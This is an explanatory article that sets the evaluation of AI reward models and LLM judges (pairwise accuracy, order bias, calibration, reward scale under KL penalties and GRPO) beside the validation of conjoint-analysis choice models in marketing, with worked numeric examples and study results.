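The older Gemma-based model does worse than chance on the hard pairs, which suggests that it often scores polished responses above better ones. Testing it only on easy pairs would make it look nearly as good as the newer model.

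Benchmark builders can also control difficulty through the gap in quality between the answers. For *RMB*, Zhou, Zheng and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4 rate answers on a five-point scale and used only pairs whose ratings differed by less than 2.5 points. Even a very good model scores lower on a test made up of pairs of similar quality, as also happens with utility-balanced conjoint questions.

The source of the answers also matters. Zhou and colleagues collected theirs from 14 language models, from the top to the bottom of public leaderboards, and favoured pairs whose two answers came from different models. A reward model may get some of these pairs right by recognizing a stronger model's style. It can't use that clue in best-of-n, where one policy writes all the candidates.

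Accuracy also depends on how many answers the model has to choose from. On *RMGAP* (2026), a benchmark of varied preferences, Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B gets 70% of pairs right but finds the best answer in a list only 49% of the time. The size of the drop depends on how the errors are distributed across prompts. Suppose a test has 100 prompts, each with one good answer and three bad ones, and a reward model gets 75 of the 300 comparisons wrong, for a pairwise accuracy of 75%. Its best-of-4 accuracy is also 75% if the errors all fall on the same 25 prompts, but 25% if they fall on 75 different prompts.

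On the harmlessness pairs in RMB, InternLM2-20B-Reward and Gemini 1.5 Pro had nearly the same pairwise accuracy, 67.0% and 66.1%, but they scored 49.9% and 29.9% when they had to prefer the best answer to every other answer in a list. One possible reason is that InternLM2 gives each answer a single score, so underrating a good answer tends to produce several errors on the same prompt. Gemini compared answers directly, and its errors may have been spread across more prompts.

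Rankings can also reverse between benchmarks. In results compiled in *Diffusion Reward Models* (2026), QRM-Gemma-2-27B scores 76.7% on RewardBench 2 and Starling-RM-34B scores 45.5%. On JudgeBench, which uses difficult questions with objectively correct answers, Starling scores higher, at 63.8% to 57.5%. Starling had also topped the original RewardBench when it came out.

### How often annotators agree

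When the labels come from people, annotators often disagree. *Diffusion Reward Models* reports that in MultiPref, a dataset in which several annotators compared the same two answers, they disagreed about which answer was better on 45.6% of the pairs. They agreed more often about harm, giving fully consistent judgments on 87.1% of examples. In HelpSteer2, where annotators rated single answers from 0 to 4 for helpfulness, ratings of the same answer differed by at least two points in 43.5% of cases.

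Disagreement between people limits pairwise accuracy, just as inconsistent respondents limit the hit rate. But this limit applies to agreement with people, and many benchmarks use labels from an AI. Zhou and colleagues checked the GPT-4 labels in their benchmark, RMB, by asking three people to judge a random sample of pairs. The labels matched the human judgments 75.4% of the time for helpfulness and 78.0% for harmlessness. For the original RewardBench, the figures were 74.8% and 89.1%. They attribute RewardBench's higher agreement on harmlessness to its easier question of whether an answer refused a harmful request, whereas RMB also asks which of two harmless answers is better.

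Several language models agreed with RMB's labels more often than people did. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, for example, matched 83.8% of the helpfulness labels. Some of that extra agreement is probably because Claude and GPT-4 favor similar responses, so it is weak evidence that Claude predicts people's preferences better than other people can.

Benchmark builders handle unclear cases differently. For the Factuality domain of RewardBench 2, Malik and colleagues kept an answer only if both AI judges gave it the same label. This makes the labels more reliable but removes some of the hardest cases. Zhou and colleagues didn't let their human annotators declare a tie, while Ai and colleagues allowed ties and kept them as a third label, which lowers the chance level to 33%.

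The reward model can produce ties of its own, especially if it gives whole-number or other coarse scores. In *Think Before You Score* (2026), Bai, Tang and colleagues describe two ways of counting them. If a model gets 35 of 100 pairs right, gets 15 wrong and ties on the other 50, leaving out the ties gives an accuracy of 70%, while counting each as half right gives 60%. Such ties aren't rare. When Bai and colleagues had Qwen3.5-9B, a small model, score images one at a time, it tied on 57% of the pairs in one benchmark.

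### When the order of the answers matters

An ordinary reward model scores each answer separately, so the order of the answers doesn't matter. But many developers show both answers to a language model and ask which is better. These models often choose a different answer when the order changes.

*Will the Judge Flip?* (Shaik, Villuri and Doboli, 2026) tested four small judges on 534 pairs from JudgeBench. Swapping the order of the two answers reversed between 32% and 50% of the verdicts, depending on the judge. On another benchmark, MT-Bench, the range was 17% to 38%. The judges' original verdicts were right 60–69% of the time on pairs where the order made no difference, but only 47–51% of the time, no better than guessing, on pairs where it did.

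Larger models have the problem too. Ai and colleagues had eight leading models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, judge pairs of answers that differed only in the position of an advertisement. Even the most stable models were inconsistent on about a quarter of the pairs. The two answers in each pair were unusually similar, so the rate may be lower when one answer is clearly better.

The direction of the bias varies between judges. *BayesJudge* (2026) found 908 comparisons in which Claude Haiku 4.5's verdict depended on the order of the answers, and in 87% of them it chose the second answer. DeepSeek-V4-Flash had only 142 such comparisons and favored the second answer much less strongly.

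Accuracy alone can hide how often a model's verdict depends on the order of the options. Bai and colleagues report that Qwen2.5-VL-72B, judging pairs of images, was right 65.8% of the time whichever image came first. Yet its verdict changed on about 25% of the pairs when the order was swapped. Each of those pairs counts as right in one order and wrong in the other, so the model's accuracy on them is exactly 50%. On the pairs where the verdict stayed the same, the model was right about 71% of the time.

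Averaging a model's judgments over several answer orders can improve accuracy. Huang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Permutation-Consensus Listwise Judging for Robust Factuality Evaluation*, gave GPT-5.4 four answers to each of 300 Factuality prompts from RewardBench 2. With one fixed order, it picked the right answer 86.0% of the time. Combining its judgments over seven orders raised this to 91.3%. Claude Sonnet 4.6 went from 86.3% to 89.7%, although that smaller gain could be due to chance. Repeating the same order gave little or no comparable benefit.

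Swapping the order of the two answers reveals a judge that always picks the first one, just as reordering the products in a repeated holdout task reveals a respondent who answers mechanically.

### How this differs from a conjoint holdout

With two options, pairwise accuracy is the same calculation as the hit rate. But conjoint holdout tasks usually offer three or more products, so RewardBench 2's four-answer format is closer to marketing practice than the original RewardBench.

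In a conjoint study, each respondent makes enough choices for the analyst to predict that person's choices individually. Preference datasets typically pool a few labels from each of many annotators, and the reward model gives an answer the same score regardless of who is judging it. Testing the model on held-out comparisons is therefore more like predicting the choices of holdout respondents from a population average.

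Reward-model tests also have no standard counterpart to market share. A test pair may have only one label, and its two answers usually appear nowhere else, so there is no share to predict. Without a share error, developers have one less way to check the scale of the rewards. Doubling every reward would change neither pairwise accuracy nor the Ties score, which compares two gaps that would both double.

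LLMAdBench is an exception because its options recur. Ai and colleagues placed advertisements in the same four positions across 258 conversations, so they could compare people's average preference for each position with the AI judges' preferences. People's average preferences were very stable from one half of the data to the other, but the AI judges systematically favoured different positions from those people preferred. Ai and colleagues point out that a judge can do this and still predict individual comparisons reasonably well.

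## Why can two models with the same hit rate lead to different decisions?

Hit rate and pairwise accuracy depend only on the order in which a model ranks the options, so two models can tie on either measure and still make very different forecasts.

Suppose two conjoint models both give watch A a higher utility than watch B for every respondent. A's lead is 0.5 points in the low-scale model and 2.0 in the high-scale model. If 62% of respondents choose A, both models have a hit rate of 62%. But under the logit formula, the low-scale model predicts a 62% share for A, while the high-scale model predicts 88%.

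Now suppose that every partworth, including the one for price, is four times as large in the high-scale model as in the low-scale model. The firm that makes A is considering a $50 price increase. This would lower A's utility by 0.5 points in the low-scale model and 2.0 in the high-scale one, which in both cases would eliminate A's lead and split the market evenly. If the firm earns $100 on each watch now and would earn $150 after the increase, its predicted profit would rise under the low-scale model and fall under the high-scale one.

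| | Profit per 100 customers now | Profit after the increase | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low-scale model | 62 × $100 = $6,200 | 50 × $150 = $7,500 | Raise the price |
| High-scale model | 88 × $100 = $8,800 | 50 × $150 = $7,500 | Keep the price |

Both models value A at $50 more than B, and they would have the same hit rate on any holdout task. If the low-scale model is right, a firm that follows the other model gives up $1,300 per 100 customers.

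### Scoring the probabilities

The economist Kenneth Train objected to hit rates, which economists also call "percent correctly predicted", in his 2009 textbook. *Using machine learning metrics to provide deeper insights* (Muñoz, Hess and colleagues, 2026) restates his argument. If a model gives one person a 99% chance of choosing A and another a 51% chance, the hit rate treats the two forecasts as identical. It also assumes that people always choose the most probable option, although the model gives the other options some chance.

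The hit rate discards more information when there are three options. Forecasts of 50/49/1 and 50/25/25 have the same favourite but very different implications for which rival a firm should worry about. Muñoz and colleagues add that the hit rate may barely change when a model improves. If the model already gives the right option a probability above 50%, a better forecast adds no hits.

Log loss, the average of the penalty that developers minimize when they train a reward model, does use the probabilities. If $p_i$ is the probability the model gave to the option that person $i$ chose, then over $N$ choices

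$$\text{log loss} = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \ln p_i$$

Lower is better. In the watch example, 62.2% of people choose A and 37.8% choose B, so the expected log losses are

$$\text{low scale: } 0.622 \times 0.474 + 0.378 \times 0.974 = 0.66$$

$$\text{high scale: } 0.622 \times 0.127 + 0.378 \times 2.127 = 0.88$$

A coin flip, which gives each watch a 50% chance, has a log loss of 0.69. The high-scale model picks the more popular watch but has a higher log loss, because it gives the other watch only a 12% chance and more than a third of people chose it.

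The low-scale model's log loss of 0.66 is the best possible for a model with no information about individuals. Expected log loss is lowest when the predicted probabilities equal the true ones. Even then it stays above zero unless everyone makes the same choice, much as the hit rate stays below 100%. Log loss also penalizes confident mistakes heavily. If someone makes a choice to which the model gave a probability of 0.1%, the penalty is 6.9. The Brier score, which averages squared differences between predicted probabilities and actual choices, penalizes such mistakes less because the penalty for a single choice can't exceed 2. It ranks the models in this example the same way.

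A log loss of 0.66 means little without a baseline. The share of uncertainty explained, written $U^2$, supplies one:

$$U^2 = 1 - \frac{\text{log loss of the model}}{\text{log loss of the baseline}}$$

The low-scale model explains 4% of the uncertainty relative to a coin flip, and the high-scale model explains −27%. John Hauser introduced this measure in *Testing the Accuracy, Usefulness, and Significance of Probabilistic Choice Models* (1978) to give a firmer basis to the likelihood ratio index, which analysts already used. SAS's software manual *Model Fit and Goodness-of-Fit Statistics* gives that index the same form and a range of 0 to 1. That range applies to the data used to fit the model, but an overconfident model can score below zero on new data.

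The baseline matters as much here as it does for hit rates. Hauser's 1978 method measures how much uncertainty the overall market shares remove, and separately how much more the explanatory variables remove. The low-scale model removes no more uncertainty than a baseline that uses the 62/38 split, because it makes the same forecast for everybody.

### Calibration

A model is calibrated if its probabilities match how often things happen. Among all the comparisons in which it gives an answer a 70% chance of winning, that answer should win about 70% of the time. *RewardUQ* (2026), which compares reward models that estimate their own uncertainty, uses a common summary called expected calibration error. The analyst sorts the predictions into bins, such as 60–70% and 70–80%, and computes

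$$\text{calibration error} = \sum_m \frac{n_m}{N}\left| \text{observed rate}_m - \text{average prediction}_m \right|$$

where $n_m$ of the $N$ predictions fall in bin $m$. The low-scale model has an error of zero and the high-scale model has an error of 26 percentage points.

A well-calibrated model isn't necessarily useful. *RewardUQ* counts every pair in both directions, so a 70% forecast for one answer is also recorded as a 30% forecast for the other. With pairs entered both ways, a model that predicts 50% for every pair has a calibration error of zero, even though its forecasts don't distinguish good answers from bad ones.

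Errors can also cancel within a bin. *Calibrated Preference Learning* (Thies, Bengs and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a forecaster who predicts a 30% chance of rain on two kinds of day. If it rains on 20% of one kind and 40% of the other, and the two are equally common, the pooled forecasts look perfectly calibrated although they are wrong for both kinds. A reward model could similarly be overconfident about jokes and underconfident about code. Thies and colleagues also found that reward models' calibration on a popular benchmark correlated strongly but not perfectly with their accuracy. A developer who picks the most accurate model will therefore often get good calibration too, but still has to check it.

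If only the scale of a model's utilities is wrong, dividing them all by one number can correct it. Dividing the high-scale model's utilities by 4 changes its 88% to 62% without changing any hits. Machine-learning researchers call this temperature scaling. *Know What You Don't Know* (2025) applies it to models that score the steps of a solution, and describes choosing the divisor that gives the best calibration on validation data, for example by minimizing the Brier score.

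Marketers do the same thing when they adjust a simulator's scale to fit holdout choices. The adjustment is especially important in conjoint surveys that use ratings, because the size of the partworths depends on an arbitrary rating scale. Sawtooth Software's *Including Holdout Tasks in CVA Questionnaires* urges users of the company's ratings-based product to make this adjustment in every study. But if people answer holdout tasks more consistently than they shop, the adjusted simulator will still be overconfident about the market.

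### Scale in the smartwatch study

Hauser and colleagues tested in their smartwatch study how much scale depends on how a survey is run. Some respondents saw text descriptions with simple pictures, the default in most conjoint software. Others saw realistic images and could switch between a detailed view, a top view and a view of the apps. The researchers also varied the incentives. In some groups, one respondent in 500 would receive a watch, cash or both, worth $500 in total, with the split depending on their answers. The other groups had the same chance of a cash prize, but their answers didn't affect it.

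The respondents were Americans aged 20 to 69 who were interested in smartwatches but didn't own one. Each answered two holdout tasks in addition to the estimation tasks. Of the 1,693 people who finished the survey, 1,147 returned three weeks later for the market-like task with all twelve designs. The researchers dropped those who had always chosen no watch, which left 1,044.

The main comparison is between the 275 people who saw text and had no incentives and the 270 who saw realistic images and had incentives. Because respondents could decline to buy, random guessing would be right 25% of the time in the survey and 7.7% of the time on the delayed task.

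| | Text, no incentives | Realistic images and incentives |
|---|---|---|
| Hit rate in the survey | 64% | 77% |
| Hit rate on the delayed task | 24% | 39% |
| Uncertainty explained in the survey | 34% | 53% |
| Uncertainty explained on the delayed task | 16% | 33% |
| Relative scale in the survey | 1.00 | 0.86 |
| Relative scale on the delayed task | 0.35 | 0.61 |

Hauser and colleagues report the survey hit rates for the estimation task, so the delayed task is the more demanding test. The better survey had a higher hit rate and explained more of the uncertainty on both tasks.

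The scale estimates from the survey alone give the opposite result. The researchers set the text-only survey's scale at 1.00, and the better survey's scale was lower, at 0.86. Some earlier studies had treated a high scale as a sign of accurate answers, and an analyst who did so here would conclude that the realistic images and incentives had made the data worse. Hauser and colleagues suggest instead that text questions are easy to answer consistently, but that this consistency doesn't carry over to choices that look more like shopping.

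On the delayed task, scale fell by 65% in the text-only group and by 29% in the other. Suppose each survey found that a typical respondent preferred one watch to another by 2.0 points, which implies an 88% chance of choosing it. Applying these reductions lowers that chance to 67% for the text-only survey and 81% for the other. Both surveys overstated the chance, the cheaper text-only one by much more.

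The images seem to have mattered more than the incentives. On the delayed task, realistic images alone raised the relative scale from 0.35 to 0.53, while incentives alone raised it to 0.41.

A change in scale alone can't explain the higher hit rates, and the relative partworths also changed. Relative to a $150 price difference, the importance of the watch band rose from 1.88 to 2.46, and that of the face rose from 1.38 to 1.60. Some of the improvement may also have come from people choosing more consistently, which raises the highest hit rate any model could reach. In either case, a firm could not have matched the better survey by rescaling the partworths from the text-only one.

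It is less certain that the delayed task gives the right scale for a real market. Choosing among twelve watches is harder than choosing among three, and people's tastes may drift over three weeks, so some of the extra randomness could come from the task itself. In a follow-up test, respondents judged the delayed task closer to a real purchase than ordinary holdout tasks were. But Hauser and colleagues define the true scale as the one that best describes what people do in the market, which nobody can observe before launch.

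### Silver or gold?

To see how much harm an error in scale would do, Hauser and colleagues simulated a market with two firms whose watches differ only in colour. About 66% of respondents preferred silver. The innovator chooses its colour first and the follower second. Prices then settle at a Nash equilibrium, where neither firm could earn more by changing its own price.

The innovator chooses silver in both cases below. The follower's best response depends on the scale, even though the relative partworths are the same in both.

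| True scale | Follower's profit with silver | Follower's profit with gold | Better colour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 72.7 | 81.2 | Gold |
| 0.4 | 112.6 | 106.6 | Silver |

The profits are price multiplied by market share, without costs, so they amount to dollars per potential customer.

When scale is high, a small difference in price moves many customers. If both firms sold silver watches, competition would push their prices down, so the follower earns more by selling gold watches to a smaller group. When scale is low, customers respond less to price, so both firms can charge more even if their watches are identical. The follower then earns more by sharing the larger group that prefers silver.

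Gold is more profitable for the follower when the scale is above about 0.6, and silver when it is below. A follower that relied on the text-only survey, with its scale of 1.00, would choose gold, but the scale from the delayed task was 0.35, which favours silver. The better survey's scale was 0.86 before adjustment, which also favours gold, and 0.61 after it, where the two colours are almost equally profitable.

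Hauser and colleagues estimate that the wrong choice could cost the follower over $100 million. They assume that the true scale is 0.8 but the follower mistakenly believes it is below the cutoff, so the follower chooses silver and loses $8.50 per potential customer. They set the market size at 11.9 million units, Apple's estimated watch sales in 2016.

That figure illustrates what could happen and isn't an estimate of what these surveys would have cost a firm. By the researchers' reasoning, the most trustworthy estimate of the true scale is 0.61, the adjusted estimate from the better survey. At that scale, choosing the wrong colour costs almost nothing. The text-only survey would also have caused the opposite mistake, choosing gold when silver was better. At a true scale of 0.4, that would cost $6 per potential customer, or about $71 million.

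The effect on price depends less on being near a cutoff. Across the scales Hauser and colleagues considered, the equilibrium price varied by $158, which would change revenue by more than $1.8 billion on sales of 11.9 million watches. They found the same pattern in another team's data on digital cameras, where the predicted price fell from $275 to $195 as the scale rose from 0.6 to 1.2.

Despite this, conjoint users almost always keep the scale from the survey. Many say they have no market data to adjust it with, particularly for new products. A shop-like task run some time after the survey can provide data for the adjustment before the product goes on sale.

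### When scale matters for a reward model

Developers train reward models on log loss but usually test them on pairwise accuracy. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a work on deep learning theory, argues that they should also check calibration and what happens when they use the model.

Training can easily produce a reward model with too large a scale. Most pairs have only one label, so a pair on which people would split 62/38 enters the data simply as a win for one answer. If a large network learns to order every training pair correctly, it can always reduce the penalty further by making all the score gaps bigger, which pairwise accuracy would not reveal. *Bayesian Preference Learning for Test-Time Steerable Reward Models* (2026) describes predicted probabilities converging to 1 as a common failure of reward models.

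Whether the inflated scale does harm depends on how developers use the scores. Best-of-n picks the answer with the highest score, and that answer stays the same if every score is multiplied by four or changed in any other way that preserves the order. Sun, Shen and Ton (2024), in *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling*, argue from this that a reward model used to find the best answer doesn't need to predict probabilities. It only has to rank the answers correctly, which an ordinary classifier can learn to do.

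The order is not enough for reinforcement learning with a KL penalty. The solution given earlier was a policy $\pi^*$ proportional to $\pi_{\text{ref}}\, e^{r/\beta}$. To see why, let $Z$ be the number that makes its probabilities sum to one. For a given prompt, the objective can then be rewritten as

$$\mathbb{E}[r] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}) = \beta \ln Z - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi^*)$$

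The policy doesn't affect $Z$, and a KL divergence is never negative. The right-hand side is therefore largest when the last term is zero, which happens only when $\pi = \pi^*$.

Suppose A and B are two answers that the starting model gives equally often, and $\beta$ is 1. A reward model that puts A ahead by 0.5 leads to a policy that gives A 62% of the time, and one that puts A ahead by 2.0 leads to a policy that gives A 88% of the time, the same percentages as in the watch example. If the starting model gave A only 20% of the time, the figures would be 29% and 65%. The first policy would then usually answer B and the second would usually answer A, even though the two reward models have identical pairwise accuracy.

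These percentages mean something different from market shares. A firm wants its predicted 62% to match what customers do. A developer who knows that A is better may want the policy to give A every time, and uses the penalty partly because the reward model could be wrong. The developer has no observed share to check 62% or 88% against.

Developers can also undo a change of scale, because the solution depends only on $r/\beta$. With the high-scale reward model, setting $\beta$ to 4 brings the policy back to 62%. A firm can correct its estimate of scale, but it can't change how strongly its customers respond to price. For a developer, a common scale factor is mainly a danger when $\beta$ stays fixed, for instance when a team replaces its reward model but keeps the old training settings. If the new model's scores are twice as spread out, the penalty is effectively half as strong.

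Retuning $\beta$ can't correct a reward model whose score gaps are in the wrong proportion. Suppose three answers are equally likely at the start and deserve rewards of 0, 1 and 2. With $\beta$ at 1, the best policy gives them 9%, 24% and 67% of the time. A reward model that scores them 0, 1 and 4 ranks them in the same order, but its policy gives them 2%, 5% and 94% of the time. No value of $\beta$ makes the two policies match, because $\beta$ scales both gaps by the same factor, and the upper gap is three times the lower one when they should be equal. The same problem arises if a reward model's score gaps are too large on only some kinds of prompt, since a single $\beta$ applies to all prompts.

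Some training methods remove differences in the overall scale of rewards. In group relative policy optimization (GRPO), the policy writes several answers to each prompt, and the algorithm subtracts the group's average reward from each answer's reward and divides the result by the group's standard deviation. With two answers, reward gaps of 0.5 and 2.0 both become +1 and −1, so the two reward models have the same effect.

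*What is the Alignment Objective of GRPO?* (2025) explains that dividing the rewards by their standard deviation $\sigma$ is like replacing the penalty weight $\beta$ with $\beta\sigma$. A reward model with four times the spread gets four times the penalty, and the two cancel. But $\sigma$ shrinks during training as the policy settles on one answer to a prompt, which weakens the penalty. Normalization also discards the size of the gap between rewards. With two answers, the rewards become +1 and −1 even if they differ by only 0.01.

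Even with normalization, scale matters when developers add several rewards together. Suppose a program gives an answer 1 point for passing a factual check and 0 for failing it, and the developer adds this to the reward model's score. Answer B passes, while answer A fails but is more pleasant to read. If the reward model scores A higher by 0.5, B wins by 0.5 overall. If it scores A higher by 2.0, A wins by 1.0. The reward model's pairwise accuracy is the same in both cases, but even best-of-n would pick a different answer.

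GRPO doesn't prevent this if it normalizes only the total reward. *MO-GRPO* (2025) proves that rescaling individual rewards can change which policies GRPO favours, and proposes normalizing each reward separately before adding them. *Quark Medical Alignment* (2026), which combines pass-or-fail criteria with reward-model scores to train a medical system, takes a similar approach but measures each reward's average and spread once, on answers from the starting policy. Recomputing them during training made the combined target shift as the policy changed.

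## Do conjoint models that predict survey choices also predict sales?

Respondents who pick a $399 watch in a survey don't have to pay for it, so they may choose expensive features more readily than they would in a shop. The survey also shows them every product and lets them choose any of them, while a shopper may never have heard of one brand and may find another out of stock. Schipper (2021), in the master's thesis *Identifying variables impacting external validity of conjoint analysis*, adds that people may spend days or weeks choosing a camera but make several such choices within minutes in a survey. Respondents have few distractions, but also little reason to think hard.

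Holdout tasks can't reveal these differences because they have them too. Suppose respondents give price half as much weight as they would in a shop. They do this in both the estimation and holdout tasks, so the model predicts the holdout choices well. Sales figures would show the problem, because the firm would lose more customers after a price increase than the simulator predicted. A comparison with sales also tests whether the scale suits the market, whether the respondents resemble actual buyers, and whether the survey left out something that matters in the shop.

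Feit, Beltramo and Feinberg write in *Reality Check* (2010) that partworths estimated from surveys are often markedly inconsistent with those inferred from purchases.

### Grocery sales and a music service

Few researchers have published comparisons of conjoint predictions with actual sales. Orme and Heft (1999), in *Predicting Actual Sales with CBC*, say this is because the companies that own the data have no incentive to release it. Companies may also be more willing to release successes than failures.

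For their own comparison, Orme and Heft interviewed 600 shoppers in five grocery stores. Each shopper answered 15 choice tasks about a product category they often bought, with pictures of the packages and realistic prices. The stores supplied a year of checkout data for the three categories, which had three, five and six brands. Orme and Heft compared the shares predicted by five versions of the model with actual shares in eight periods with different prices.

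| Partworths | Share error (points) | Correlation with actual shares |
|---|---|---|
| One set for everyone | 4.65 | 0.905 |
| One set, with price effects that differ by brand | 3.92 | 0.951 |
| One set for each of six segments | 3.14 | 0.967 |
| Six segments, with price effects that differ by brand | 3.31 | 0.967 |
| One set for each person | 2.87 | 0.973 |

Orme and Heft expected to adjust the scale but didn't need to. In the smartwatch study, by contrast, scale was much lower in a more realistic task than in the survey. The results may differ because grocery shoppers give a familiar $2 product about as much thought in the shop as in a survey.

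The conditions were unusually favourable. The respondents shopped in the same stores that supplied the sales data, none of the products was new, and in two of the categories the brands had roughly equal shelf space. In the third, the researchers modelled premium and discount brands separately because their shelf space differed so much. They also dropped 45 of the 156 weeks of data because prices had just changed. A conjoint simulator can't predict stockpiling, which raised purchases in one category as much as sixfold when products were on sale.

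The high correlations are also weaker evidence of useful predictions than they seem. When some brands sell far more than others, a forecast that gave each brand its usual share and ignored price would correlate strongly with sales too. But that forecast would not help a retailer set prices, which was the purpose of the survey.

The advantage of individual partworths hasn't always carried over to sales. Researchers compared four commercial pricing studies, covering 43 products, with about two years of weekly scanner data. Models with individual or segment partworths predicted market shares about as well as models with a single set for everyone, even though the models had performed differently on holdout tasks. A firm that chose its model by hit rate could therefore choose a more complex one without improving its sales forecasts.

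Schipper examined why some forecasts of consumer-goods sales are more accurate than others, using studies of products such as batteries, cigarettes and dairy foods. The gap between conjoint shares and market shares was smaller when a study had more respondents and when people bought the product often, and larger in markets with more products. Schipper also trained machine-learning models to predict market shares from the conjoint forecast and these other variables, but the best model did only slightly better than the baseline.

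These studies all concern products already on sale. Wlömert and Eggers (2016), in *Predicting New Service Adoption with Conjoint Analysis*, tested forecasts for a new music streaming service. They surveyed 2,679 music consumers before the service launched and contacted the same people five months afterward to find out who had adopted it. This is closer to the forecast a firm needs before a launch. Unlike a comparison with market shares, it also tests predictions about individuals.

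The standard survey had a hit rate of 49%, compared with 59% for a version designed to make people take their answers more seriously. Random guessing would score 25%, since people could choose one of three options or none. Asking people first which option they preferred and then whether they would buy it also improved the predictions, but combining the two changes did not improve them further.

### Making survey answers count

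Incentive alignment gives respondents a reason to answer as they would in a shop. In the most direct version, the researcher selects one of a respondent's choices at random and gives them the chosen product plus a fixed budget minus its price, so anyone who picks an expensive product they don't really want may end up with it.

Ding, Grewal and Liechty (2005), in *Incentive-aligned conjoint analysis*, tested conjoint predictions in a Chinese restaurant. Some diners made hypothetical choices among dinner specials, while others had an incentive because their choices had real consequences. The model then predicted which of 20 dinners, if any, each person would choose. It was right for 48% of the diners with incentives and 26% of those without. The groups averaged only 27 people, so the difference amounts to about six diners. Those with incentives were also more sensitive to price. In a second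 experiment, with snacks, the chosen option was among the model's top two predictions 36% of the time with incentives and 16% without.

Later results vary widely. *Crossing incentive alignment and adaptive designs in choice-based conjoint* (Sablotny-Wackershauser, Lichters and colleagues, 2024) lists several. In an experiment on digital cameras with about 23 people per group, the hit rate was 62% with incentives and 14% or 21% without, depending on how much the researchers paid the control group. In an experiment on movie streaming, the hit rate was about 90% with or without incentives. In a third experiment, incentives helped predict which camcorder people chose during the survey but made no difference to predicting their choice two weeks later.

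*Incentive alignment in conjoint analysis* (Schramm, 2025) combined 134 results from 34 articles with 12,980 participants. On average, incentives raised the hit rate by 12%, much less than in the restaurant study. They helped more with durable goods and services than with everyday purchases, and more when respondents had a better chance of receiving something. Incentives also helped more in adaptive surveys, according to Otto von Guericke University Magdeburg's *A new meta-analysis published in Marketing Letters*.

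In an experiment with food processors, Sablotny-Wackershauser and colleagues compared adaptive and standard surveys, with and without incentives. In the adaptive surveys, people first configured an ideal product, then said which similar products they would consider, and finally chose among those in a knockout tournament. Everyone had a 1-in-30 chance of winning a food processor and the rest of a €400 budget, so the holdout choices had real consequences in every group. A separate group of 107 people answered only holdout tasks, so the researchers could test predicted shares on people whose answers had not been used to fit the models.

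The table averages the hit rates over three tasks and the share errors over five. Random guessing would give a hit rate of about 14%.

| Survey | Hit rate | Share error in the separate group |
|---|---|---|
| Standard, no incentives | 22.5% | 9.4 points |
| Standard, with incentives | 32.4% | 8.6 points |
| Adaptive, no incentives | 37.6% | 7.1 points |
| Adaptive, with incentives | 45.7% | 6.8 points |

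Incentives raised the hit rate by 10 points in the standard survey and 8 in the adaptive one, so here the two improvements roughly added up. Incentives improved share predictions much less consistently. In ten comparisons, covering five tasks and two kinds of survey, they reduced the share error in six and increased it in four. A firm that only needs to forecast shares therefore has less reason to pay for incentives than the hit rates suggest.

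Incentives are also awkward to use for products that don't exist yet. One solution is to make a short list of real products, keep the list hidden from respondents, and give each winner the product they would like best according to their partworths. Sablotny-Wackershauser and colleagues used this method in an experiment with an adaptive survey about fitness trackers, in which respondents had a 1% chance of winning. The hit rate was 45% with incentives and 36% without.

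Even when respondents' choices have real consequences, they differ from ordinary purchases. Respondents spend money the researchers gave them, on products laid out side by side. Incentives address the lack of a real payment, but in a shop, people may still not know about some products or be able to find them.

### Matching the simulator to known shares

Managers usually expect a simulator to reproduce the current market before they trust its forecasts. When it doesn't, the analyst can adjust it. If everyone has the same partworths, two common adjustments fit into the logit formula:

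$$\hat{S}_j = \frac{e^{\alpha V_j + \delta_j}}{\sum_k e^{\alpha V_k + \delta_k}}$$

The exponent $\alpha$ changes the scale for all products at once. The constant $\delta_j$ raises or lowers the utility of product $j$ alone.

Suppose the simulator predicts shares of 42%, 35% and 23% for watches A, B and C, as in the first example, but their actual shares are 30%, 50% and 20%. No positive exponent can correct this, because A would always stay ahead of B, but a constant added to each watch's utility can. The constant is the logarithm of the actual share divided by the predicted share, which gives −0.34 for A, 0.36 for B and −0.14 for C. The simulator then matches the market exactly, but this is no evidence that the partworths are right, because constants calculated this way would match any actual shares.

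Corrections for distribution use outside data on where products are sold, and the right correction depends on what shoppers do when they can't find their favourite. Suppose two watches are equally popular, but only half the shops stock the second one. Multiplying each watch's share by its availability and rescaling gives 67% and 33%. But if each shopper visits only one shop and buys a watch there even if their favourite is missing, the first watch gets every sale in half the shops and half the sales in the others, or 75% overall.

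In *Market Share Constraints and the Loss Function in Choice-Based Conjoint Analysis*, Gilbride, Lenk and Brazell (2008) adjust each partworth by adding a correction drawn from a normal distribution centred on zero. They make the distribution's variance as small as possible while still matching the known market shares. They treat the shares as a constraint rather than as further evidence about preferences, because managers have to make many judgments to define the current market. In simulated data and a commercial study, the method reproduced the known shares without systematically distorting the preferences found in the survey.

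### Does a match today validate a forecast for a new product?

Tuning a conjoint model to match current market shares does not test whether it can predict sales of a future product. Different adjustments can match the same current shares and still give different forecasts.

Suppose watch X has a leather band and watch Y a metal one. Leather's partworth, estimated from the survey, is 0.3, but X's higher price cancels this out, so the simulator predicts a 50/50 split. The actual split is 60/40. One analyst decides that people like X's brand and adds a constant of 0.405 to X's utility. Another decides that the estimate for leather was too low and raises it from 0.3 to 0.705. Both simulators now predict 60/40.

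The maker of Y then asks what would happen if it switched to leather at the same price. The first simulator predicts that Y's share would rise to 47%, and the second predicts 57%. We can't tell from today's sales which prediction is right, because leather and X's brand always appear together.

Even without tuning, models that fit current sales about equally well can make very different predictions about a new product. Products in one of Orme and Heft's categories came in plastic bottles, and respondents hardly cared whether the bottles were round or square. Orme and Heft simulated a brand with a square bottle adding a round one. The brand's share rose by 68% in the model with one set of partworths for everyone, but by only 11% in the model with individual partworths. Across all the sales data, the two models' share errors differed by less than 2 points.

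The forecasts differ so much because of how the logit formula treats similar products. With one set of partworths for everyone, an identical copy of a product gets the same share as the original and draws customers from every brand in proportion to that brand's share. With individual partworths, people who dislike the brand still dislike it in a round bottle, so most of the new bottle's customers come from the old one. Orme and Heft argue that 11% is probably more realistic, but they had no sales data for a new bottle to check this.

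The best reply to the objection is to tune the model on some market data and test it on the rest. An analyst could set the constants using one year's shares, then predict shares after the next year's price changes. Records of individual purchases also help. Feit and colleagues combined such records with a conjoint survey about minivans, and the combined model predicted held-out market choices better than a model based on the conjoint data alone.

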